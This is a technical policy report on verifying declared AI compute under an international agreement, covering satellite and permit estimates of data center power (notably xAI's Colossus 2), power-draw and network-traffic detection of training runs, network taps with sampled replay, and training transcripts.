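Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find a site and estimate what is inside. They usually start from a lead, such as a news report or a company announcement. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already studied in Indiana.

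The researchers tell an AI data center from a warehouse by looking for rows of cooling units with fans on top, lines of backup generators beside the building, and a substation. In China the substation is often inside its own building, with only the cables visible. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put up the shell. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

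Permits provide details that satellite images leave out. Data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the power of each. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site at peak demand, so their total capacity is a rough guide to the site's size. At the largest AI sites, however, backup capacity is increasingly well below peak demand.

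The main estimate of power comes from the cooling, because almost all the electricity that computing equipment uses ends up as heat:

*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and fans, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, converts to almost exactly the same figure.

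A second formula turns power into chips:

*chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)*

Server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking inside the servers. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment. If the owner hasn't disclosed the chip type, the researchers infer it from their estimates of what the owner had bought by the previous quarter. The purchase estimates for xAI come from Epoch AI's study of xAI's data centers, so an inspector who checked xAI's chip register against both sets of figures would be using much of the same evidence twice.

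Estimates of completion dates depend partly on rules of thumb. Epoch AI allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, and postpones the date if cooling or power is still missing by then. *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies this method to a 170-megawatt campus in Inner Mongolia, along with more direct evidence. Epoch AI judged that one building was running because cars had appeared outside and colored streaks over some of its fans showed that the blades were turning. For another, it found a local government notice that the owner had filed for completion around 23 September 2026, and added three months for installing the servers. It also multiplied a building's planned capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district. That adjustment is sensible on average but could be far off for a single building.

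### How large the errors are

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice what Epoch AI's model predicts. Errors in practice have been smaller. In the two cases where the researchers obtained the true cooling capacity, their estimates were nearly perfect. Elsewhere, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data, so it would probably do somewhat worse at a new site. More generally, Epoch AI estimates that a figure for IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

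Combining several sources can narrow the range. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, based on evidence that included reported capacity, cooling and chips. The estimates ran from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

The largest mistake Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying equipment. Its researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size. They calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was so unrealistic for the building's size that it revealed the mistake. A misidentification that inflated the total by 30% might have gone unnoticed.

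Images have also shown owners exaggerating their progress. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" of its 100-megawatt site in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this with an image from 3 April showing unfinished foundations. Some of the foundation was still bare in August. The company may have meant something narrower by the phrase, so a declaration would need agreed definitions for each stage of construction.

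### Colossus 2 and the missing gigawatt

On 17 January 2026 Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational and was the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Two days later Epoch AI replied that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) gives the cooling capacity as 350 megawatts and reports that Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May.

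Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives the site's history:

| Date | Evidence | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | 121 chillers, enough for 200 MW; gas turbines not fully connected | Not yet operating |
| 19 October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | 239 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | First array of large outdoor coolers almost complete | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | First array running, second about half built | 490 MW |
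| 15 June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW and turbines for about 900 MW | 946 MW |
| February 2027 (projected) | Third building complete | 1,531 MW |

The forecast for May was close. The site's power also depends on which equipment is counted. In June, the servers could draw about 830 megawatts and all the computing equipment about 946 megawatts. With Epoch AI's usual multiplier of 1.4, the whole site could draw about 1.3 gigawatts. An owner could honestly declare any of these figures, so an agreement would have to specify one.

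The 946-megawatt estimate depends on figures from the owner. SpaceX told investors that the site had two clusters of 110,000 chips each and was adding at least 220,000 more chips, and it gave the power of each cluster. Epoch AI added up the power and multiplied the total by 1.14. It used the images to check the result, and the estimate based on cooling was about 10% lower.

SpaceX's own figures leave the question open. Its *S-1/A*, a prospectus for its share sale, put the combined "compute power" of Colossus 1 and 2 at approximately 1.0 gigawatt, which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates 340 megawatts of IT power for the older site, or about 300 for its servers, so Epoch AI's total for the two sites would be 1.13 gigawatts. The prospectus may have described the sites before the latest expansion was finished.

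### Working backward to a number of chips

Suppose that an inspector has only the cooling estimate of 850 megawatts and wants to know how many chips the site could run. On the figures SpaceX gave investors, 440,000 chips account for 946 megawatts, or 2.15 kilowatts each. The answer then depends on how much error the inspector allows:

| Error in the cooling estimate | IT power | Chips | H100-equivalents |
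|---|---|---|---|
| None | 850 MW | 395,000 | 1.0 million |
| As large as in past comparisons | 720–1,100 MW | 335,000–513,000 | 0.8–1.3 million |
| Factor of 1.4 | 610–1,190 MW | 282,000–553,000 | 0.7–1.4 million |
| Factor of 2 | 425–1,700 MW | 198,000–791,000 | 0.5–2.0 million |

The third row includes both the 440,000 chips in SpaceX's figures and Musk's 550,000, so in June the cooling alone couldn't show which number was right. It was much more useful in January, when 350 megawatts of cooling could support at most about 163,000 such chips at full power, or 228,000 allowing for a 1.4-fold error.

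These ranges also depend on the inspector knowing the type of chip. If the site contained H100s, 850 megawatts would support about 670,000 of them, which together would have only two-thirds of the computing capacity of the Blackwell chips. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they use. The figures for Colossus 2 partly support this argument, because images can't verify a chip register, although they can expose a threefold exaggeration.

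Even an error of 10% would be serious at a site this large. It would amount to about 95 megawatts, or 44,000 chips. Those chips are equivalent to 111,000 H100s, more than the whole example site, and at 40% utilization they could perform 10^26 FLOP in 26 days. The error grows in proportion to the site, so an owner could hide the most computation at the largest declared data centers while the declared total still looked accurate.

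### Turbines that the permits didn't cover

Colossus 2 also shows how far permits can differ from the equipment installed. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* noted that an early image showed neither a substation nor turbines at the site. xAI had bought a former power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a permit.

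Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, reports in its profile *Colossus 1 & 2* that opponents who sued xAI in April 2026 believed Southaven had 33 turbines. The state regulator then confirmed 46. In satellite images from mid-May, Cleanview counted 59, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts. The counts probably differ partly because xAI was still adding turbines that spring. The state had issued a permit in March for 41 permanent generators, but none of them had arrived, so the permit listed none of the trailer-mounted turbines that were actually on site.

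Aerial photographs of Colossus 1 showed 35 turbines in April 2025, although permits covered only 15. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and that only 12 were visible by October. A private group had commissioned the flight, so outsiders can sometimes help enforce a limit on equipment as well as detect a breach. The permits helped by providing a clear legal number to compare with the photographs, and a declaration could do the same for chillers, transformers and generators.

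Colossus 2 relied on the Southaven plant and had no grid supply in May 2026, so inspectors would also have no grid company's meter to compare with the owner's figures. An agreement would need inspectors to install their own meters at private power plants, and it would have to count a plant in another state as part of the declared site.

### What inspectors would gain during construction

Baker and colleagues propose visits during construction to make sure that an AI data center has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. They borrow the idea from nuclear inspections and class it as a supplementary measure, along with satellite images, because it is limited in scope and an owner could get around it. They describe the idea only briefly, but the construction sequence that the Federation of American Scientists uses to read satellite images suggests how the visits could work:

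| Stage | What to compare with the declaration | What a visit adds to the images |
|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Site plan, boundary and planned buildings | Power plants elsewhere and leased buildings next door |
| Foundations | Floor area, depth and rows for racks | Basements, tunnels and cable ducts |
| Frame and roof | Number and size of halls | Rooms missing from the drawings |
| Power and cooling | Capacity of transformers, generators, chillers and pumps | Rated capacities, spare units and branches to other rooms |
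| Cables and racks | Rack count, power per rack and links between halls | Unused ducts and cables that leave the building |
| Start-up | Chips in a sample of racks | Power and cooling measured at full load |

A data center's foundations are worth photographing from above before the roof is built, even if inspectors can visit. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the foundations may show where the rows of racks will go, and the roof permanently hides this layout from satellites.

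Visits during the fourth stage would probably improve the estimates most. An inspector can read a chiller's capacity from its label instead of inferring it from the fans. But operators install spare units in case some fail, and an owner could use the spares to cool extra chips. If a site has 20% more cooling than its declared chips need, the inspector should record which units are spare and check on later visits whether they are running.

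Tracing the cables is the best way to find a hidden room. Suppose Colossus 2's owner wanted to conceal 5,000 chips. At 72 chips per rack, they would fill about 70 racks. Each rack needs 3 square meters, including the aisles, so the room would take up 210 of the building's roughly 93,000 square meters of floor. It would use about 1% of the site's IT power, too little to notice in any estimate made from outside, but its chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in under eight months. The room would still need an 11-megawatt power supply, which an inspector would have a good chance of finding by tracing the large cables.

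An inspector can also check the declaration against the rack count. At four servers per rack, the example site's 12,500 servers would fill 3,125 racks, each needing about 41 kilowatts. If the owner had installed 80-kilowatt connections at every rack position, the inspector could ask why. Preparing for denser chips would be a good reason, but the owner would then have to declare the later upgrade.

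The schedule is harder to copy from nuclear plants. xAI put Colossus 2 in a building from 2023, so there were no new foundations for an inspector to see. SpaceX says in its S-1/A that the first cluster was online in 91 days. Epoch AI's images suggest a longer period, from land clearing in February 2025 to operation in October, so the company must have started counting later. Requiring plans 180 days before construction would delay such a project by almost as long as the work itself, and companies would fight it. A shorter notice period for conversions would be more realistic. Inspectors could then compare the halls with the drawings that the original builder filed with the local authority, which predate any plan to put AI chips there.

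### Expansion and refitting

Satellite images are well suited to tracking a site's growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI could see that the roof of Colossus 2's third building was half complete, eight months before Epoch AI expected the building to open. An inspectorate with the same images would have had plenty of time to ask for a revised declaration.

Inspectors have much less time to detect equipment on wheels. Between March and May 2026, according to Cleanview, xAI installed 19 more temporary turbines with a total capacity of about 500 megawatts. With an overhead of 1.4, that would power about 166,000 of the site's chips. For the expanded site, Epoch AI projects about 1,390 megawatts of fixed cooling and assumes that mobile coolers could bring the total to 1.5 gigawatts. A list of essential equipment that covered only permanent machinery would therefore miss a large part of a site's capacity.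 An agreement could require notice before any large generator or cooler arrives, fixed or mobile, and inspectors could order satellite images every few weeks to check.

Replacing the chips inside a finished hall may change nothing visible in satellite images. If the owner of the example site swapped its H100s for the chips at Colossus 2, it could run about 59,000 of the new chips within the same 127 megawatts of IT power, equivalent to 150,000 H100s. They would fill only about 820 racks, leaving nearly three-quarters of the rack positions empty. An inspector who relied on rack counts would mistakenly think the site had lost computing capacity.

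Racks that dense need liquid cooling, so the owner might have to run new coolant pipes through halls designed for air cooling. An inspector would notice this work on a visit, and the contractors would have records of it. If a hall already had liquid cooling, the next replacement could involve little more than deliveries, and inspectors would have to rely on the chip register and on opening the racks.

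### Finding sites that nobody declared

Satellite images are much weaker evidence when the inspector has to find an undeclared site than when the location is known. The Federation of American Scientists regards them as suited to data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, but poorly suited to finding even large ones from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI uses a threshold of about 100 megawatts for most sites and warns that smaller ones are harder to find.

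These figures are the working judgments of experienced analysts, and nobody seems to have tested them in a blind search. They are also based mostly on projects that companies announced and sought permits for, which a government hiding a cluster would not do. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%). This isn't a detection rate, because its researchers deliberately leave out most data centers that opened before 2024 and prioritize large ones, so some of the missing capacity is at sites they could easily have found.

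European regulators could use their energy database, which covers much smaller sites, to properly test how well analysts find data centers in satellite images. They could give analysts images of a region without the list of its data centers, then check what share of the sites of each size the analysts found. The result would still overstate how often analysts would find sites that someone had tried to hide.

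The thresholds become less reassuring every year as chips improve. A site with 50 megawatts of IT power and the chips used at Colossus 2 would have the computing power of about 59,000 H100s and could perform 10^26 FLOP in 50 days. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a data center with 10,000 chips. If those chips were H100s, the site would need only about 13 megawatts of IT power, far below the range in which the satellite analysts are confident. Finding it is plausible only if inspectors also have leads from chip sales, electricity companies or informants.

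A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s would need only about four chillers like those at Colossus 2, and a hospital or factory could easily have that many. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that massive chillers are hard to hide, which is surely right for a site with hundreds of them.

Some much larger clusters also lack obvious cooling. A standard Amazon data center has no visible fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack chips more densely. An owner trying to avoid attention could pack them less densely and accept the extra cost.

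Shared buildings cause a different problem, because inspectors may know a building exists without knowing how it is used. A cloud company may rent one hall to an AI developer and the next to a bank. Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a data center or how much of it each user occupies, even when its estimate of total power is good. A state could declare such a building as an ordinary data center, and satellite images would give no reason to doubt it. Inspectors would therefore need the right to visit at least a random sample of the large data centers declared to contain no AI chips.

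Thermal images might help with both small and shared sites, because heat from a hall shows that it is in use. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that can take thermal images at 3.5-meter resolution. The Federation of American Scientists expects that to be enough to show useful signs at data centers, but leaves the question to future research. The images would still look much the same whether the servers were training a model or processing bank transfers.

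Putting a data center underground hides the building, but the heat still has to leave, and the vents or warm water might show up in thermal images. Carrying away the example site's 178 megawatts in water that warms by 10°C would take more than 4 cubic meters of water a second, about the flow of a small river. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would need only a twentieth as much, which a city's sewers or an existing factory's cooling system could absorb.

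Baker and colleagues accept that inspections guided by satellite images would struggle to find sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden, or training spread over many small clusters. But they argue that hiding a site well usually involves more people. Only a few companies know how to build data centers underwater, and the staff of any company hired to do so could report it. A large underground hall would need many workers to dig it, and suppliers of its transformers and pumps would have sales records. A government could order all these people to stay silent, however, and the smallest sites would still be the hardest to find because they need the fewest workers and suppliers.

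## Checking declared use against power draw and network traffic

Inspectors can learn more about how a known site is used from instruments inside it than from satellite images, because a large training run makes thousands of chips work in step, while chips that run inference mostly handle separate requests at different times. Baker and colleagues sort the possible evidence into six layers: security features built into AI chips, taps on the network, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They want each layer to be able to verify compliance on its own, so that a regime can survive the failure of one. They expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers substantially improve them.

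### How training shows up in the power supply

In each step of a large run, every chip computes on its own share of the data, then stops to combine its results with those of the others. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that a chip runs close to its maximum power while it computes and can fall close to idle while it communicates. Because all the chips switch together, their swings add up to tens or hundreds of megawatts in the largest jobs. In measurements from a job on racks of H100s, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, which means each cycle lasted between a third of a second and five seconds.

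*EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for training racks, puts the drop in power draw for an H100 at about 80%. A run on all 100,000 chips at the example site could therefore make demand rise and fall by about 56 megawatts, nearly a third of the site's total. Inference does not produce similar swings, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

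These swings can reach the public grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of fast grid measurements by the American utility Dominion. The measurements contained a regular cycle of about 0.4 hertz, which at first looked like a stability problem. Dominion also recorded a much faster oscillation that lasted about two hours, and the owner of a data center confirmed that the site's backup power units had caused it. A regular pulse is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that anyone is training a model.

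### Telling training from inference

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter on a site's power supply could detect the pulse that training steps produce in power draw. The pulse's timing varies because each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, and an overheated chip or a congested link can slow a run for hours. They therefore adapted a sonar method that tracks a tone as its frequency drifts. In simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

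The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Utilities usually compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, so inspectors would need their own meter, which they could clamp onto the cables of an existing site. Testing each five-minute recording separately at a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about three false alarms a day, so inspectors would do better to judge a whole day's recordings together.

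A probe on a single chip's power cable picks up much more detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used five-second recordings of one Nvidia H200 while it trained or ran 17 language models and did 25 kinds of non-AI work. Training stood out mainly because the chip updates the model's parameters at the end of each step. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use. This method needs no new equipment, but the operator's own software collects the readings, so the operator could falsify them.

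Both of these classifiers learn from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, started from the declaration instead. He recorded an H200 while it was idle or ran inference with one small model, then built a monitor that flags anything unlike those recordings. An operator who wants to mislead inspectors is generally harder to catch than an honest one, so all four experiments also included disguised training:

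| Experiment | What it measured | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | A whole site's power, in simulation | At least 96% of runs detected | At least 87% of runs detected over a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one H200, in 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings | 97% accuracy in sorting training, inference and other work | 48–100% detected, or at least 98% with an extra test |
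| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings from nine types of chip | 98% accuracy | 43% detected in the hardest case |
| Kimpson | Current into one H200, over 23.4 hours | All recordings flagged | At least 99.9% of recordings flagged |

Disguise also slowed training by 28–69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. In small-scale training by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise required roughly two to four times as much computation for the same result. But none of these figures comes from a real cluster backed by a determined state. In its 2024 report on verification mechanisms, MIRI expected classification by power use to be difficult against such an opponent.

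Kimpson's method suits a declaration best, because an alarm means that a chip did something its owner hadn't declared. That activity need not be training, since the monitor was in alarm almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation.

The monitor's accuracy depends on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, an obvious failure. When training got into the recordings, the monitor could fail to raise an alarm for hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recordings, make them on several days, and occasionally run known training to confirm that the monitor responds. A company that served hundreds of models would need recordings of every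 kind of work they did.

False alarms could also overwhelm inspectors at a large site. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, the example site's 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond when many chips raised alarms at once, since a large run needs thousands of chips.

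A site's total energy use reveals much less than how its power draw changes over time. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that energy totals alone could not rule out hidden work as large as a chip's entire declared capacity, and that even rerunning the declared work left room for about 6%.

### Why the power signal is fading

The swings can damage generators and destabilize long transmission lines, so data center owners have a legitimate reason to smooth them, which would also remove the signal that inspectors want. Choukse and colleagues describe three ways to smooth the swings. Software can give the chips extra calculations during the pauses. Nvidia's GB200 chips can keep their power above a set floor, up to 90% of the maximum. In a simulation based on real training data, this floor raised energy use by 10.5%. Energy storage in each rack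 can absorb the swings with little waste.

Owners and manufacturers are already adopting these methods. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes smoothing built into the company's later racks. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a software smoother "completely mitigated" the pulses on a very large training cluster. Inspectors therefore can't treat a flat power reading as proof that a cluster is running inference, or as a sign that its owner is hiding something.

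An agreement could require owners to declare any equipment that smooths their power draw and to let inspectors put meters between the energy storage and the chips. These measures would not help if the chips did the smoothing themselves, because the chips would actually be using the extra power.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the signal, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, which is inference. It then updates its parameters according to how well those answers score. If separate groups of chips do these two jobs, most of the cluster may look like an ordinary chatbot service. The recordings by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson covered several forms of fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, so the accuracy reported from them may not carry over to it.

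Developers can also spread training over several sites, so that each site's meter records only part of the power swing. MIRI's 2024 report warns that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Inspectors might then see nothing unusual unless they compared readings across sites.

### Limiting the links between chips

Network traffic is harder to disguise than power draw, because chips that train one model have to exchange real data. An agreement can therefore limit the links between chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that knowing which chips and network parts are connected helps to verify claims about training. The owner would declare a network plan, and inspectors would compare it with the cables, switches and speed of each link.

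MIRI's report gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only slow links to everything else. Users' requests and the model's answers would fit through the slow links, but the updates that chips exchange in training would not. At 40% utilization, 128 H100s working alone would need about 63 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. They could still reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 230 days, so a regime with limits that low would need smaller groups or additional checks.

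Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, work through the numbers for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. They assume that each group of chips holds a copy of the model, that the copies exchange one 2-byte number per parameter in every training step, and that a step takes 10 seconds. For inference, they assume a group of 72 chips that each produce 10,000 tokens a second:

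*training: 671 billion × 2 bytes × 2 (sent and received) ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 270 billion bytes a second*

*inference: 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 million bytes a second*

Training therefore needs almost 200,000 times as much bandwidth between groups as the inference does. If inspectors capped the traffic at 2 million bytes a second, enough for the inference, a single training exchange would take more than 15 days instead of 10 seconds.

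Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested the idea on two servers with two A100 chips each. Training averaged 1 to 3 billion bytes a second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10,000. Generating images produced bursts of about 700,000 bytes a second, below their proposed cap of 1 million. The cap would have to vary with the number of chips in the group, since it is slightly too low for the 72 chips in their calculation.

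Training methods designed for slow connections are the main threat to this approach. One such method reduced the traffic in a test from more than 10 trillion bytes to about 100 billion. With a hundredfold reduction, each step in the DeepSeek example would still take almost four hours on average under the cap of 2 million bytes a second, and a run that normally takes 29 days would take more than a century. But researchers are still improving these methods, so inspectors would have to review the cap regularly.

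A more practical problem is that models would load slowly through the capped link. At 2 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 takes up 1.3 trillion bytes, which would take nearly eight days to transfer. Inspectors would have to lift the cap for each new model or supervise a separate way to load it. The cap would also obstruct reinforcement learning across several groups of chips, because the chips that produce answers need frequent copies of the updated parameters.

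In the test, monitoring software on the servers reported the traffic every 15 seconds. A rival state would have little reason to trust software running on the owner's machines. It could place more trust in slow cables and switches that its own inspectors had examined. Such hardware would suit a site declared for inference only, since the owner could not go back to large-scale training without visible work on the network.

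### One request through Cankaya's system

A cap limits how much data passes but doesn't show what the data contains. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, proposes a system that could check the contents without showing them to a rival. His 2026 working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, assumes that the operator and the inspecting state both have highly skilled hackers and that neither trusts the other's chips. The system records evidence of everything that enters or leaves a group of chips but later examines only a random sample.

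Suppose an owner declares a group of a few hundred chips for inference with one approved model. Customers' questions arrive and the answers leave over the group's only link to the outside. A network tap on the link copies all the traffic. It divides the stream into blocks without identifying where each question begins or ends, and computes a hash of each block, the same kind of short string that could seal an entry in a site declaration.

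The tap sends the hashes over an optical fiber that splits in two, so the operator and the inspectors receive identical copies. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sent nothing else. Another device receives and retransmits the signal, which removes any message hidden in its timing or its light. The customer's words never leave the data center, but the operator can no longer change its record of them without being detected.

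The operator keeps the original traffic and writes a list of what the blocks contain. The list might state that blocks 5,001 to 5,040 hold one customer's question and the answer. Months later, the inspectors choose block 5,020 at random. They send their challenge over a one-way link to a small group of computers inside the data center. These computers are cut off from all other networks. The operator trusts one of them, the inspecting state trusts another, and a third party trusts at least one more.

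The operator gives these computers the original blocks, along with the model and the settings it used. Each computer hashes the blocks and compares the results with the stored hashes. It then runs the question through the declared model and checks whether it gets the same answer. It can also screen the exchange for forbidden uses. If all the computers agree that nothing is wrong, the inspectors might learn only which hashes passed.

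The check can fail in three ways. If the operator can't produce blocks that match the hashes, it fails the challenge. If the model gives a different answer, the operator may have used another model or given false settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers produce different results, they release none. The last two failures lead to an investigation, but the draft doesn't yet specify the procedure.

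The tap would not detect a training run that stayed entirely inside the group. But to benefit from the run, the operator would have to send the finished model or its answers out through the tapped link, where inspectors could find traffic that the declared work didn't explain. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related system and explains that the better the permitted computation predicts what leaves the cluster, the less other information the operator can hide in that traffic. Cankaya would add checks on what the chips hold in memory and on whether the declared work accounts for their capacity.

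### What a clean sample proves

Random checks work well because the number required doesn't grow with the size of the site. If a share *p* of the records breaks the rules, and each check always recognizes a violation, then:

*chance of finding at least one violation in n checks = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

If 0.1% of the records contain a violation, inspectors who check 3,000 records have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In Cankaya's example, a company with 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% would be 17 million requests. A clean sample could therefore rule out large-scale misuse but not a small number of very harmful requests. The checks on memory and capacity matter because sampling covers records rather than computing time, and a chip could do hidden work for hours while leaving very few records.

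False alarms are a harder problem. In the discussion of the draft, critics pointed out that software looking for forbidden uses will sometimes flag innocent ones. If it wrongly flagged one record in 1,000, 3,000 checks would produce about three false alarms, as many as the real violations they would find if 0.1% of records contained one. An operator could blame real violations on software error, and inspectors might get used to dismissing alarms. Cankaya accepts that the two sides need an agreed way to tell cheating from error but doesn't yet have one. A check against a list of approved models would be less vulnerable to this problem, because it involves much less judgment.

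Another critic doubted that inspectors could reproduce a company's calculations exactly, because small differences in software or hardware can change a model's answer. Cankaya replied that inference is normally repeatable if the operator records the software, the hardware, the arrangement of the chips and the number of requests processed together. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it.

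Training across several sites is also awkward, because an enormous amount of data would leave each one. Cankaya suggests treating each site as a separate island and sampling its fiber links at random. The system also doesn't address undeclared data centers, a problem he considers important but outside the draft's scope.

### What engineers have tested

Taps are cheapest on the links between a data center and the outside world. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates their upfront cost at less than 0.01% of the site's cost. The chips at his example site would have cost about $3 billion in 2025, so the taps might cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Links between the chips carry far more data, and he expects that taps there will have to be introduced gradually and use random sampling.

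Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, set out a more detailed design for the taps and their hashes. By late 2026, engineers had tested several parts of such a system separately:

| Part | Most advanced test | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring of one chip | Recordings from an H200 | Tests with many chips and large training runs |
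| Power monitoring of a site | Simulation | Measurements from a site with known workloads |
| Bandwidth limits | A cluster of four chips, and a prototype by Amodo | Tests on a modern cluster |
| Network taps | Prototypes by Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026 | Evidence that simple optical taps can handle the fastest links |
| Removal of hidden signals from traffic | A reprogrammed network switch at Rice University | A version in fixed hardware that resists tampering |
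| Exact replay of inference | A model with 4 billion parameters | Faster replay |
| Checks on memory | Early experiments by Amodo | A demonstration that a probe can tell one server's memory from another's |
| Computers that rivals use to check each other | Design and related systems | Construction and testing by hostile experts |

Amodo's pilot combines taps and replay, but only on a single rack, while the example site has 3,125 racks. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss these methods, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organization FAR.AI, described many of the methods as "not yet ready to deploy at scale".

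Cankaya would start with inference, where replay is most developed, and rely on audits of finished models until inspectors can verify training. An owner could then prove fairly soon that a declared model had answered a customer's question, but could not yet prove how the company had made the model.

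## Testing a declared training run, its dataset and a model's lineage

To prove how it made a model, a company needs a record of the training run that someone else can rerun. Suppose the owner of the example site declares a run of 10^26 FLOP on licensed text. An inspector has to be able to pick a moment in that run, repeat the next few steps and arrive at the parameters the company saved. Researchers call a record that makes this possible a training transcript:

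| Entry | Why the inspector needs it |
|---|---|
| Starting parameters | To tell whether the run began from scratch or from an earlier model |
| Code | To repeat the same calculation |
| Hyperparameters | To use the same settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters |
| Random seeds | To reproduce the choices that the software makes at random |
| Data, in order | To give each step the same examples |
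| Checkpoints | To start in the middle of the run |
| Hardware and software versions | To allow for differences in how chips do arithmetic |

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) warns that a checkpoint containing only the model's parameters isn't enough to resume a run. The training software also keeps two running averages for each parameter, its place in the data and the learning-rate schedule, and the state of its random number generator. Without these, a rerun can drift from the original.

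The extra information takes up a lot of space. The parameters of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 fill about 1.3 terabytes. If the software stores each running average in 4 bytes, the averages add another 5.4 terabytes, and 1,000 checkpoints fill 6.7 petabytes.

### Sealing the record before the inspection

If a company knew which steps an inspector would rerun, it could do those honestly and invent the rest, so it has to commit to the whole record before it learns which ones will be rerun. It can do this with hashes, which are short strings computed from data. After each step, the company hashes that step's record together with a random number and the previous step's hash. It sends the hashes to the inspectors and keeps the data. If it later altered the record of step 500, the hashes of that step and all later ones would no longer match.

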